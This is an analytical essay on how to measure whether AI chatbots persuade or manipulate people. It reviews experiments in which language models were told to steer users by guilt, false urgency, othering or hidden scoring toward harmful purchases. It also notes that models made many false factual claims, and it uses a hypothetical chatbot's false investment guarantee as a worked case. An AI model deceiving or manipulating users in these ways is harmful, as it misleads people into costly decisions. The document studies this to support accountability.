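The imagined trial from the first section shows how both errors could occur in one group. After talking to the chatbot, 150 of 500 savers moved their money, compared with 100 of 500 who had read a fact sheet. If the chatbot put nobody off, about 50 of the 150 moved because of it and the other 100 would have moved anyway. Suppose a researcher asks all 150 whether the chatbot was responsible. If 90 say yes, at least 40 of them are wrong. If only 20 say yes, at least 30 people have missed a real influence. If exactly 50 say yes, the total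 is right, but some of them may be people who would have moved anyway, in which case as many others have missed the chatbot's influence.

### What people can still report reliably

Asking people questions can still be useful. They are generally better at reporting what they think now than at explaining how they came to think it, so researchers can ask for an opinion before and after a conversation and work out the change themselves, without asking whether the AI influenced anyone. Glickman and Sharot (2025) used this method on a small scale in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on about 33% of the trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs, and on only 0.3% of the trials where it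 matched.

That method works well for judgements that people can repeat hundreds of times, but the saver moved her money only once. For a decision like hers, the most useful record would be a note, written before the conversation, of what the money is for, how large a loss she could bear, and what would persuade her to switch funds. If she had written that she must not lose the money for her daughter's education, and then put all of it into shares the next day, an investigator could see the conflict without relying on her memory. Naaman does something similar in his own work, turning to AI only after writing down his own thoughts so that, as he told Science News, "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine".

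Writing down a position can make a person more reluctant to change it, so such a record may weaken the influence that researchers want to measure. Leaving a gap of several weeks, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, reduces that risk but gives other things time to change the person's mind. Their control group let them account for those other influences, but an individual saver has no control group.

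What she said at the time can also be good evidence of what she believed. If she texted her brother that evening that the fund was guaranteed, the text would show that she had taken in the false claim and thought it worth passing on. The text would be stronger evidence than the same statement made a year later, when she knows that the guarantee was false and that it matters to her complaint. It wouldn't prove that she would have kept her bonds without the guarantee, but it would make it much harder to argue that she had ignored the false claim.

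She is also the best source on some questions that she can answer without knowing what caused her decision, such as whether she felt rushed or ashamed during the conversation, and whether she wants to keep the fund now that she knows the guarantee was false.

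## Randomised experiments on AI persuasion

Because people are poor judges of what has influenced them, researchers who want to know whether AI changes decisions mostly rely on randomised experiments.

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published nine experiments of this kind with a total of 10,101 participants. They ran one on each of three subjects (investing, public policy and health supplements) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). The investing task is very close to the saver's case. Participants believed they were trying out a new AI investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in the UK, between a steady fund of large companies and a riskier fund of young ones. The researchers then randomly gave them one of three things:

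- Explicit steering: a conversation with a language model that had instructions to win them over to one of the funds by manipulative means.
- Non-explicit steering: a conversation with the same model, which had the same goal but no instruction to manipulate.
- Flip cards: six short cards to read, with no AI involved. Three gave reasons to buy the favoured fund and three gave reasons to avoid the other one.

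Participants then divided the money again. The researchers counted a belief as "flipped" if someone who had put most of the money in the other fund now put most of it in the favoured one. They counted it as "strengthened" if someone who already leaned towards the favoured fund moved into it at least half of the money they had put in the other fund, for example by going from 60% to 80%.

The experiments also measured behaviour. In the investing task, participants received a £1 or $1 bonus that they could keep or stake on their chosen mix of funds, apparently with a chance of doubling it or losing half. In the other two tasks, they could give up part of their pay to support a campaign group or try a supplement. Each task also included an action that cost nothing, either signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The funds, campaign groups and supplements were invented.

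### Reading the odds ratios

The DeepMind team reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the imagined trial from the first section, 150 of 500 savers moved their money after talking to the chatbot, so the odds of moving were 150 to 350, or 0.43. In the fact-sheet group, the odds were 100 to 400, or 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.71.

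An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot made no difference. The ratio of 1.71 here means that the chatbot group had 50% more movers (150 instead of 100), not 71% more. Odds ratios exaggerate differences like this whenever the outcome is fairly common, as most outcomes in these experiments were.

The table shows the main results for all three countries combined. Each cell compares a group that talked to the AI with the group that read the cards, giving the result for explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second. A dagger marks a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

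| Outcome | Public policy | Investing | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief strengthened | 1.46† / 1.39† | 4.76† / 3.53† | 1.04 / 0.73† |
| Belief flipped | 2.10† / 1.83† | 3.44† / 3.05† | 1.42† / 0.79 |
| Petition signed or advice sought | 1.34† / 1.25† | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money given up or staked | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52† / 1.38† | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Explicit steering had a large effect on investment choices. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 65% switched to the favoured one after explicit steering, compared with 35% after the cards. The effect on staking was smaller, with 62% staking their bonus after explicit steering and 52% after the cards. The staking result is better evidence that the conversation made people confident than that it made them follow the model's advice, because participants staked the bonus on whatever mix they had ended up with, even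 if they had rejected that advice.

Pooling the results hides differences between countries. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, the Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to sign, pay or donate. Ranking the countries by beliefs alone would therefore have given a different order from ranking them by actions alone.

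### The choice of control group

After explicit steering by the AI, 49% of the relevant participants strengthened their belief in the investing task and 59% did so in the health task. The cards strengthened the beliefs of 17% of people in the investing task and 58% in the health task. Because the odds ratios in the table compare the AI with the cards, they show a large effect for investments and no advantage for supplements, even though the AI strengthened beliefs slightly more often in the health task.

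The likely reason is that the cards had different styles. The investing cards read like summaries from financial analysts, while the health cards read like reviews from enthusiastic or disappointed customers, such as someone who had fallen asleep within 15 minutes of taking a tablet. The DeepMind team acknowledges that its health cards were unusually effective and that this may explain some of the differences between topics. The results therefore don't show that people are safer from AI when they ask about their health than about their savings.

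The cards were also one-sided, so the experiment compares two attempts at persuasion and doesn't show what people would have chosen if nobody had tried to persuade them. Besides having a different author, a conversation lasts longer than a card and responds to what the person says. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a political conversation with an AI model shifted opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but its experiment was much smaller. At least some of the investing effect is therefore probably due to the conversational format.

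The right control group depends on the purpose of the comparison. A regulator deciding whether to allow investment chatbots would want to compare them with whatever customers use now, which might well be slanted cards. The brother wants to know what the manipulation added, which is best measured by comparing the two groups that talked to the AI.

### More manipulation, similar results

The DeepMind team used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues from El-Sayed and colleagues. These included appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging a group of outsiders). At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

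Explicit steering produced more than three times as many manipulative replies as non-explicit steering, but this made almost no difference to the participants. After explicit steering, 14.7% gave money to the campaign group and 40% signed the petition, compared with 14.6% and 39% after non-explicit steering. Across all three subjects, explicit steering had a detectably larger effect than non-explicit steering on only three of twelve outcomes: strengthened beliefs about investments and both kinds of belief about supplements.

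So the number of manipulative cues in a transcript is a poor guide to whether the conversation changed anybody's mind. Process harm can occur without outcome harm, and vice versa, in practice as well as in theory. If the chatbot's replies to the saver were full of appeals to guilt and false deadlines, that would be only weak evidence that they led her to move her £20,000.

This finding has limits. The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, but two of the three outcomes where explicit steering made a difference were in health, so nobody knows how manipulative those conversations were. The count is also uncertain, because the model that did the counting agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones. Under non-explicit steering, about one reply in eleven still contained a cue, even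 though the model had no instructions to manipulate, and those cues may have been enough to influence people.

The team also checked which cues went with success. Conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the participant agreeing with the model. Conversations that contained othering, or that sowed doubt about the people and institutions around the participant, were more likely to. (These are the corrected results. The team found an error in how it had filtered the data for the first version of the paper.)

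These results don't establish which tactics work. The researchers randomly assigned the type of steering but left the use of guilt to the model. The model may have used guilt mainly when a participant was resisting, in which case the guilt would be a sign that the persuasion was already failing. Only a trial that added guilt at random could test whether guilt itself has an effect.

### Choices fixed in advance as harmful

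The DeepMind experiments can't show that anyone was worse off, because neither fund was the wrong choice. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* by deciding beforehand which options were bad. They gave 233 people three scenarios each, about either shopping or an emotional problem such as a quarrel with a close friend.

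In the shopping scenarios, participants read a request from an imaginary customer with particular needs and a budget, and rated four unnamed products. One suited the customer. Another resembled an online scam, with attractive terms and hardly any reviews. A third had features the customer hadn't asked for and cost too much, and the fourth was cheap at first but came with a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. In the emotional scenarios, the good option was to deal with the problem actively, and the bad ones were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

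Participants then talked for at least ten turns with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version had instructions to give unbiased help. The manipulative version had a hidden scoring system, which awarded 100 points for getting the participant to choose a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and nothing for the good one. The third version had the same scoring system plus a list of established psychological tactics.

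In the shopping scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative version and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, an unexplained discrepancy, but the gap is large either way.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Giving the model a list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people switched, which fits the DeepMind result. Once a model has been given a goal, it seems to manipulate people about as effectively without instructions on how to do it.

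Oddly, however, the neutral group in the shopping scenarios switched to a harmful option almost as often as to the good one (28.3% and 31.7%). Sabour and colleagues suggest that the neutral version had its own biases. Alternatively, some participants may have disagreed with the researchers about which product was best, since it can be sensible to pay more than planned for better features. Barnhill's definition of manipulation requires somebody to judge what is in the target's interest, and this experiment shows that this can be difficult even for a purchase like a fitness tracker.

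The experiment also can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of honest selling. Unlike the neutral version, which was meant to help, the manipulative version was meant to sell a product, so the difference between their results includes the effect of any truthful points it made in favour of a bad product. A fourth version, instructed to recommend the same product openly and truthfully, would have shown how much of the effect depended on manipulation.

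Ethics rules explain much of what is missing from both sets of experiments. Sabour and colleagues screened out people who reported mental or physical health conditions, so the people most likely to suffer from manipulation did not take part. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers explained the best answers to everyone afterwards. The DeepMind team tried more aggressive instructions only in simulated conversations between language models. The share of replies with a manipulative cue rose to 64.5% in these simulations, but the simulated users also behaved differently from real people. The team also stopped participants in the policy task from leaving the browser window, so they couldn't discover that the campaign groups were fictional, whereas the saver could have quickly looked up her fund.

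Experiments like these will never include a real loss on the scale of £6,000, but researchers could ethically test the effect of removing manipulative tactics instead of adding them. A bank that already has an investment chatbot could give a random half of its customers a version that filters out invented deadlines and unsupported guarantees. If those customers then cancelled fewer purchases and complained less than the other half, that would be evidence about real harm, obtained without making anyone worse off.

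### Real money and later measurements

Participants in these experiments can often guess which answer the researchers want, and some will give it to be helpful. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Someone who has just spent ten minutes with a chatbot that kept praising one fund can easily guess what the experiment is about, and because the £200 is imaginary, they lose nothing by moving it to please the researchers.

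Demand effects should be weaker when pleasing the researchers costs participants money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate as much of it as they liked to Save the Children. Before deciding, some had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

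Compared with the control group, people who talked to the canvassers gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. This is good evidence that AI can change what people do with real money. Demand effects are less of a worry because donating cost participants money, and the comparison with canvassers reduces that worry further. Both the canvassers and Claude asked for donations to the same charity, so participants in both groups had the same clue about what the researchers wanted. A wish to please might have raised both figures, but it wouldn't easily explain why Claude's was about three times as high.

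The canvassers were at a disadvantage because they had to type, couldn't paste in prepared answers, and couldn't start writing until the other person had replied. They might well have done better on a doorstep. For the saver's case, the bigger problem is that £1 received a few minutes ago is very different from £20,000 in savings. Donating to a charity also isn't normally a harm. The experiment supports the second of the brother's four claims, that AI can change a decision, but it wasn't designed to test the other two disputed claims.

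Researchers can also survey participants again later to see whether the effects last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the donors and the participants in three related experiments on political opinions. The 2,782 people who answered the political questions again had talked to an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The donors received a new £1, and neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect.

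The researchers argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That seems right, since few participants would remember months later which side they were supposed to take. But the argument only applies to the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 could be real persuasion that wore off, politeness, or a mix of the two.

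Earlier follow-ups were shorter and found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. The DeepMind team and Sabour and colleagues took all their measurements straight after the conversation, so their figures are best read as the effect at its peak.

How long persuasion needs to last depends on the decision. If it fades within months, an election campaign that persuades voters in spring may have lost most of the effect by autumn. The saver, however, moved her money the next day. An effect only needs to last that long to influence a decision that takes one tap and is expensive to reverse.

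### Facts as the main lever

The instructions that made Claude a good fundraiser came from research on which kinds of argument work. In the largest of these studies, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They randomly assigned the models strategies such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or "deep canvassing", in which the persuader asks open questions and listens sympathetically.

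The most effective strategy, supplying a lot of facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than having no strategy. Telling the model about the listener's views and background added less than half a point on average, though many people had expected this to be AI's most dangerous advantage.

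Models that made more checkable claims in a conversation also tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The researchers randomised the models' instructions rather than the number of claims, so they did not directly test the effect of making more claims. Across strategies, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with so few strategies to compare, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99.

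The 2026 experiments came closer to a direct test. Hackenburg and colleagues put AI up against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and the AI won comfortably, even after the debaters had received about eight hours of coaching. The researchers then limited the AI, which normally wrote almost 300 words in under a second, to replies of about 50 words at human typing speed. The average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits changed more than the amount of information, but participants' ratings of the AI fell most on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned from it, as one would expect if information explained its advantage.

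Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in an election (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). The experiments covered the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted people's preferences more than video advertisements usually do. Facts and arguments about policy worked better than arguments about the candidates' personalities, according to Nature Asia (2025).

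Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* summarises both 2025 studies as showing that AI persuades more by piling up factual claims than by psychological manipulation. This slightly overstates the evidence. Storytelling, moral appeals and deep canvassing are ordinary campaign techniques, so the experiments show that factual claims persuade better than other legitimate methods, but they provide little evidence about guilt trips or false deadlines. The DeepMind results are better evidence on manipulative tactics, and they suggest that such tactics add little to the effect of whatever else a model says. Politics may also be a special case, since someone asking a chatbot whether to leave her husband is less likely to be swayed by statistics.

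### Whether persuasion by facts respects autonomy

If AI persuades people mainly through facts, that seems good for autonomy, since rational persuasion does no process harm. If a saver moves her money because she has learned how fees and compound growth work, she makes a better decision than she could have made before.

Whether this applies to the experiments depends on why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations and say they can't distinguish between them with their data. Each claim might strengthen the case slightly. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the number of arguments itself as a sign that the case must be strong.

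The first two are ways of responding to reasons, but the third is a mental shortcut, and exploiting it looks much more like manipulation. An AI that makes 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation makes one about every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check them and probably too fast to think about most of them. El-Sayed and colleagues say that sound arguments stop counting as rational persuasion when the listener can't follow the vocabulary, and it seems natural to say the same when she can't follow the pace.

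Researchers could test whether people count arguments instead of weighing them by replacing half of the relevant claims with an equal number of true but irrelevant ones. If people were just as persuaded, it would mean they were counting.

True claims can also mislead by what they leave out. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both 2025 studies, points out that the democratic ideal that the better argument wins depends on people being able to consider reliable information about many positions. The models in these experiments argued for a side that the researchers had assigned. A chatbot that told the saver twenty true things about the growth of share funds, and nothing about crashes, would also be presenting only one side.

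We don't usually say that lawyers and politicians violate anyone's autonomy by arguing for one side, but their listeners know whose side they are on and can discount what they hear. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. This makes the results a less certain guide to real campaigns, but it also makes the persuasion fairer than in the saver's half-hour, when she may have assumed that she was getting neutral advice.

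### What inaccurate facts change

The factual claims that models made in these conversations were often wrong. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check more than 466,000 claims, and validated a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. The instruction to use more facts made the models most persuasive, but it also made some of them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

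The method that looks most like rational persuasion also produced the most falsehoods. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia.

A false claim damages autonomy in a way that a one-sided selection of true claims doesn't, because the listener's own reasoning then misleads her. She can think of a missing counterargument herself, but if she believes that a 2% fee is 0.2%, she can't compensate for the error. She is also unlikely to notice it, since participants in the 2026 experiments were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were inaccurate.

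It is much less clear that the falsehoods made the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think the falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The better evidence is that inaccurate claims were not associated with extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found much the same in 2026, when accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* says more bluntly that AIs are equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie.

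These results don't quite settle the question Bengio and colleagues left open, whether AI can instil false beliefs as easily as true ones. Participants rated their agreement with political opinions, such as that a policy is a good idea, which reasonable people can hold for good or bad reasons. The researchers did not ask them afterwards whether they believed each false claim. Winning support for a tax by misquoting a statistic doesn't show that an AI could convince somebody that a fund can't lose money.

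If true and false claims are equally persuasive, companies could make their chatbots more accurate without making them less persuasive, and would have little excuse for not doing so. The same finding is a problem for the brother, because the chatbot's defenders could say that a truthful version would have persuaded just as many savers, so the false guarantee made no difference. The total would be the same, but a truthful version might persuade different savers, and fail to persuade those who cared only about not losing their money.

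## From a group average to one person's decision

Suppose researchers repeat the imagined trial from the first section but give the comparison group no advice instead of a fact sheet. A month later, 175 of the 500 savers in the chatbot group (35%) have switched to the share fund, compared with 100 of the 500 in the other group (20%). The figures about savers here and below are invented. The AI raised switching by 15 percentage points. If the saver was one of the 175, did she switch because of the AI?

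*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) separates two problems that statisticians often treat as one. Someone deciding whether to open the chat wants to know the effect of a cause, and the trial shows her that she has a 35% chance of switching if she uses the chatbot and a 20% chance if she doesn't. A brother whose sister used the chatbot and switched wants to know the cause of an effect, that is, whether using the chatbot made her switch. The trial wasn't designed to answer that question, and recruiting another 10,000 savers wouldn't settle it.

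### Four kinds of saver

Statisticians usually approach this by giving each person two potential outcomes: what she would do with the AI and without it. Only one of the two happens, so nobody can observe both. Since each outcome is either "switch" or "stay", there are four kinds of saver.

| Kind of saver | With the AI | Without the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always switches | Switches | Switches |
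| Persuaded | Switches | Stays |
| Put off | Stays | Switches |
| Never switches | Stays | Stays |

To say that the AI caused the saver's switch is to say that she is one of the persuaded. But the trial can't sort people into these kinds, because everyone who switched after the chat either was persuaded or would have switched anyway, and the two look the same. The average effect is the share persuaded minus the share put off, and very different populations can produce the same 15 points. Here are the two extremes, per 100 savers:

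| Kind of saver | If the AI puts nobody off | If it puts off as many as possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always switches | 20 | 0 |
| Persuaded | 15 | 35 |
| Put off | 0 | 20 |
| Never switches | 65 | 45 |

In both columns, 35 savers switch with the AI and 20 switch without it. But the AI changes the decisions of only 15 of those 35 savers (43%) in the first column, and of all 35 in the second.

### How the bounds arise

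Algebra confirms that these are the extremes. If x is the percentage persuaded, then 35 − x always switch, since 35% switch with the AI. Since 20% switch without it, the percentage put off is 20 − (35 − x), or x − 15. The remaining 80 − x never switch. No share can be negative, so x lies between 15 and 35. The persuaded therefore make up between 43% and 100% of the 35% who switched after the chat.

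This is the range for the probability of causation, the probability that someone who had the chat and switched would have stayed without it. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call it the probability of necessity. The general formula uses the risk ratio, which is the share who switch with the AI divided by the share who switch without it (here 35/20, or 1.75):

- Lowest possible value: 1 − 1/(risk ratio), or 0 if the ratio is below 1.
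- Highest possible value: the share who stay without the AI divided by the share who switch with it, or 100% if that comes out larger.

The upper limit drops below 100% only when the shares who switch with and without the AI add up to more than 100%. If 90% switched with it and 40% without, the range would be 56% to 67%. Tian and Pearl proved that the limits are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions.

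The formula assumes that whether a person gets the AI is unrelated to what she would do with or without it. Random assignment ensures this inside the trial, but the saver chose to open the chat. The formula also assumes that she resembles the people in the trial closely enough for their percentages to apply to her, and that those percentages are exact. With 500 savers in each group, the usual 95% margin of error puts the risk ratio anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.2, so the lower limit of 43% could be anything from about 29% to 54%. A larger trial would shrink that margin but leave the gap between the lower and upper limits. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) calls this gap irreducible uncertainty, since it remains even with the best possible data on the effects of causes.

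Economists who study persuasion often report the persuasion rate, which is easy to confuse with this figure. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines it as the share who act after a message among those who wouldn't have acted without it. If the AI deters nobody from switching, its persuasion rate is 15 out of 80, or 19%. The company could then say that its chatbot persuaded only 19% of the people who wouldn't have switched without it, and the brother could say that it caused 43% of the switches, both correctly describing the same 15 savers.

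### Assuming that nobody is put off

If the AI dissuades nobody, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity, the range shrinks to a single value, 43%. Jun and Lee rely on this assumption, and *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) calls it plausible for persuasive messages. But Dawid, Musio and Murtas caution in *The Probability of Causation* (2017) that no data could confirm it, because it concerns both of a person's potential outcomes at once.

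It seems doubtful that a chatbot moves everyone in the same direction. An honest account of past crashes would put off some savers who were about to buy, and a pushy sales pitch would put off others. Some people Bhat and colleagues interviewed had written against the assistant's suggestions because they disliked them.

Data can sometimes refute the assumption that the chatbot put off nobody. If the chatbot made savers over 60 less likely to switch, for example, it must have put some of them off. This finding would strengthen a brother's case. The average effect is fixed at 15 points, so the chatbot must have persuaded one more saver for every one it put off, which makes it likelier that any given switcher was persuaded. Assuming that it put off nobody therefore favors the company, because it gives the lowest probability of persuasion that the trial allows.

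### Why the risk has to double

If the AI deters nobody who would otherwise have made the decision, the probability of causation is exactly 1 − 1/(risk ratio), which exceeds one half only when the risk ratio exceeds 2. For example, if 20 savers in 100 switch without the AI and 40 switch with it, then 20 of the 40 would have switched anyway and the AI persuaded the other 20. The probability that the AI caused a randomly chosen switcher's decision is therefore one half. It would be higher if 41 switched with the AI, and lower if 35 did.

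By this arithmetic, the largest effect on beliefs in Google DeepMind's investing experiments (65% switched funds after explicit steering, 35% after reading cards) gives 46%, just short of the 50% threshold. The shopping result of Sabour and colleagues (61.4% chose a harmful option with the manipulative AI, 28.3% with the neutral one) just passes, at 54%. These are among the strongest effects in the literature, so most published experiments on AI persuasion, taken alone, would not settle whether the AI changed any particular participant's decision.

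Courts have often used the doubling rule to decide whether a drug or chemical probably caused someone's illness. Tian and Pearl call this a conservative reading of "more probable than not", because a ratio above 2 guarantees a probability above one half (given the assumptions about confounding), but the probability can also exceed one half when the ratio is below 2. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, makes the same point and adds that the statistics have to be weighed alongside everything else known about the case. The trial's 35% against 20% is therefore too weak to establish, without other evidence, whether the saver would have switched anyway.

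The rule also depends heavily on how common the decision is without the AI. An AI that raises switching from 5% to 20% has the same 15-point effect as one that raises it from 60% to 75%. But in the first case at least three quarters of the switches are due to the AI, and in the second the share could be as low as one fifth. It is therefore much easier to blame an AI for an unusual decision than for one that many people make every month anyway.

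### Sooner instead of never

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected to reading excess risk as the probability of causation, because an exposure can also harm people by making a disease develop sooner. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) describes a hypothetical group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years. Without the radiation, 18 would have. The radiation may have caused six of the 24 cases and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have made leukaemia develop five years sooner in everyone who was going to get it. In that case, six of the men would otherwise have fallen ill after the 20 years were up, and the radiation took healthy years from all 24. The same data fit both explanations, and studying more soldiers wouldn't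 show which is right.

The following year, Robins and Greenland extended the argument to exposures that change a person's chances of an outcome rather than determine the outcome. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, describes confusing the two fractions as one of the most common errors that expert witnesses make, and says the error has entered judicial precedents and legislation.

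The saver's trial has the same weakness. Of the 35 in 100 who switched after the chat, 20 would have switched by the end of the month anyway, assuming the chat deterred nobody from switching. But the chat may have led some or all of those 20 to switch weeks earlier. So 43% is the share of switchers who would still have been in bonds at the end of the month without the chat. Even if the chat deterred nobody, the share whose decision the AI affected in some way could be anything from 43% to 100%.

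A longer follow-up makes the problem worse. Greenland and Robins give the example of Americans born in 1860 who caught rabies. Rabies killed all of them, but they would all have been dead 120 years after infection anyway, so a study that long would show no excess deaths. Similarly, if most savers buy shares at some point in their lives, a thirty-year trial might show that the chatbot made almost no difference.

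*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* reports that courts count an exposure as a cause if the event would otherwise have happened later or not at all. Whether making an event happen sooner should count depends on how much the delay would have been worth. Five more years without leukaemia are worth a great deal. If someone puts £20,000 into a fund two weeks early, waiting would have been worth only the change in price over those two weeks, though that is still £2,000 if the price fell by 10%.

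### What can narrow the range

The most useful extra information is usually about the person before the AI reached her. Suppose a week before the trial, all 1,000 savers write down what they plan to do with their money. Half say they are thinking of moving it, and half say they plan to leave it alone.

| Written plan | Switched without the AI | Switched with the AI | Lowest probability that the AI caused a switch |
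| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking of moving | 38% | 40% | 5% |
| Meant to stay | 2% | 30% | 93% |
| Everyone | 20% | 35% | 43% |

If the saver had written by hand that she meant to stay, the lower limit now rises from 5% to 93%, and her brother has a very good case on causation. Without that note, he has almost no case. The upper limit is still 100% in every row, so even a written plan to move doesn't prove that the chat made no difference.

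Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, developed this method of working out the limits within each group, which narrows them without new assumptions. It can help even when nobody knows which group the person belonged to. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, a treatment doubles the overall recovery rate from 18% to 36%. Those rates imply that at least half of the patients who recovered after taking it did so because of it. But the treatment reduces the recovery rate from 24% to 12% in one half of the patients and raises it from 12% to 60% in the other. Most of the patients who recovered after treatment must therefore belong to the half it helped, and the lower limit for a patient from an unknown group rises to 67%.

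Researchers could keep dividing the savers by age, wealth, temperament and how often they read the financial pages, making the group more like the individual saver each time. But each division would also make the group smaller and its percentages less reliable, until she was the only person left in it.

A second way to narrow the range is to combine the trial with records of what people do when they choose for themselves whether to use the chatbot. This accounts for the saver's choice to open the chat. Suppose half of all savers consult the chatbot, and 44% of them switch, compared with 10% of those who don't. The trial found that 20% of all savers would switch if nobody had the AI. Since the half who avoid the chatbot switch at a rate of 10%, the half who consult it would have to switch at a rate of 30% without it for the average to be 20%. So of every 44 people who switched after consulting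 it, as many as 30 might have switched anyway. The lower limit falls from 43% to 32% because people who ask a chatbot about shares are already more inclined to buy them.

Combining the data can also push the figure up, sometimes by a lot. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a man who died after choosing to take a drug. In the manufacturer's experiment, 16 patients in every 1,000 died with the drug and 14 without it, so the excess-risk formula gives only a 12.5% chance that the drug killed him. Outside the experiment, where half the patients chose the drug, 2 in every 1,000 users died and 28 in every 1,000 non-users did. Since non-users were half of all patients, their deaths alone amount to 14 in every 1,000 patients, the full death rate the experiment found without the drug. So none of the people who chose the drug would have died without it, and the probability that it killed the man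 is 100%. Tian and Pearl invented these numbers to make the point, and results from real data will rarely be so clear-cut. For chatbots, few outsiders have the necessary records, because the companies hold them.

Information about the steps between the chat and the decision is less helpful to the brother. Dawid and Murtas (2014), in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, considered causes that work entirely through one intermediate step, as the chatbot would if its only effect were to make people believe in the guarantee. In that case, knowing how often the chat produces the belief, and how often believers switch, can lower the upper limit on the probability of causation but never raises the lower one, which may help the company more than the brother. In one numerical example from Dawid and colleagues, a range of 60% to 100% narrows to 60% to 76%. However, a half-hour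 conversation that includes nine good reasons almost certainly affects the decision through more than that one belief.

### Several causes at once

All of this assumes that it makes sense to ask what would have happened without the AI, but the answer can be misleading. Suppose the saver relied on the chatbot's false guarantee and moved her money at nine in the evening. Ten minutes later, a colleague she trusts sent an email recommending the fund and repeating the same false claim. Without the chat, she would still have switched that evening because of the email. The calculation therefore counts her among the savers who always switch, even though she acted on the chatbot's guarantee.

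Philosophers call cases like this overdetermination, or pre-emption when one cause takes effect first. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet killed him, even though the shell would have killed him ten seconds later. Similarly, it seems right to say both that the chatbot's lie caused the saver to move her money and that removing the lie would have changed the timing by only ten minutes. A trial provides evidence only about the second claim. This could become a common problem with AI. If five companies' chatbots would all have told her the same thing, each company could truthfully say that its own product made no difference.

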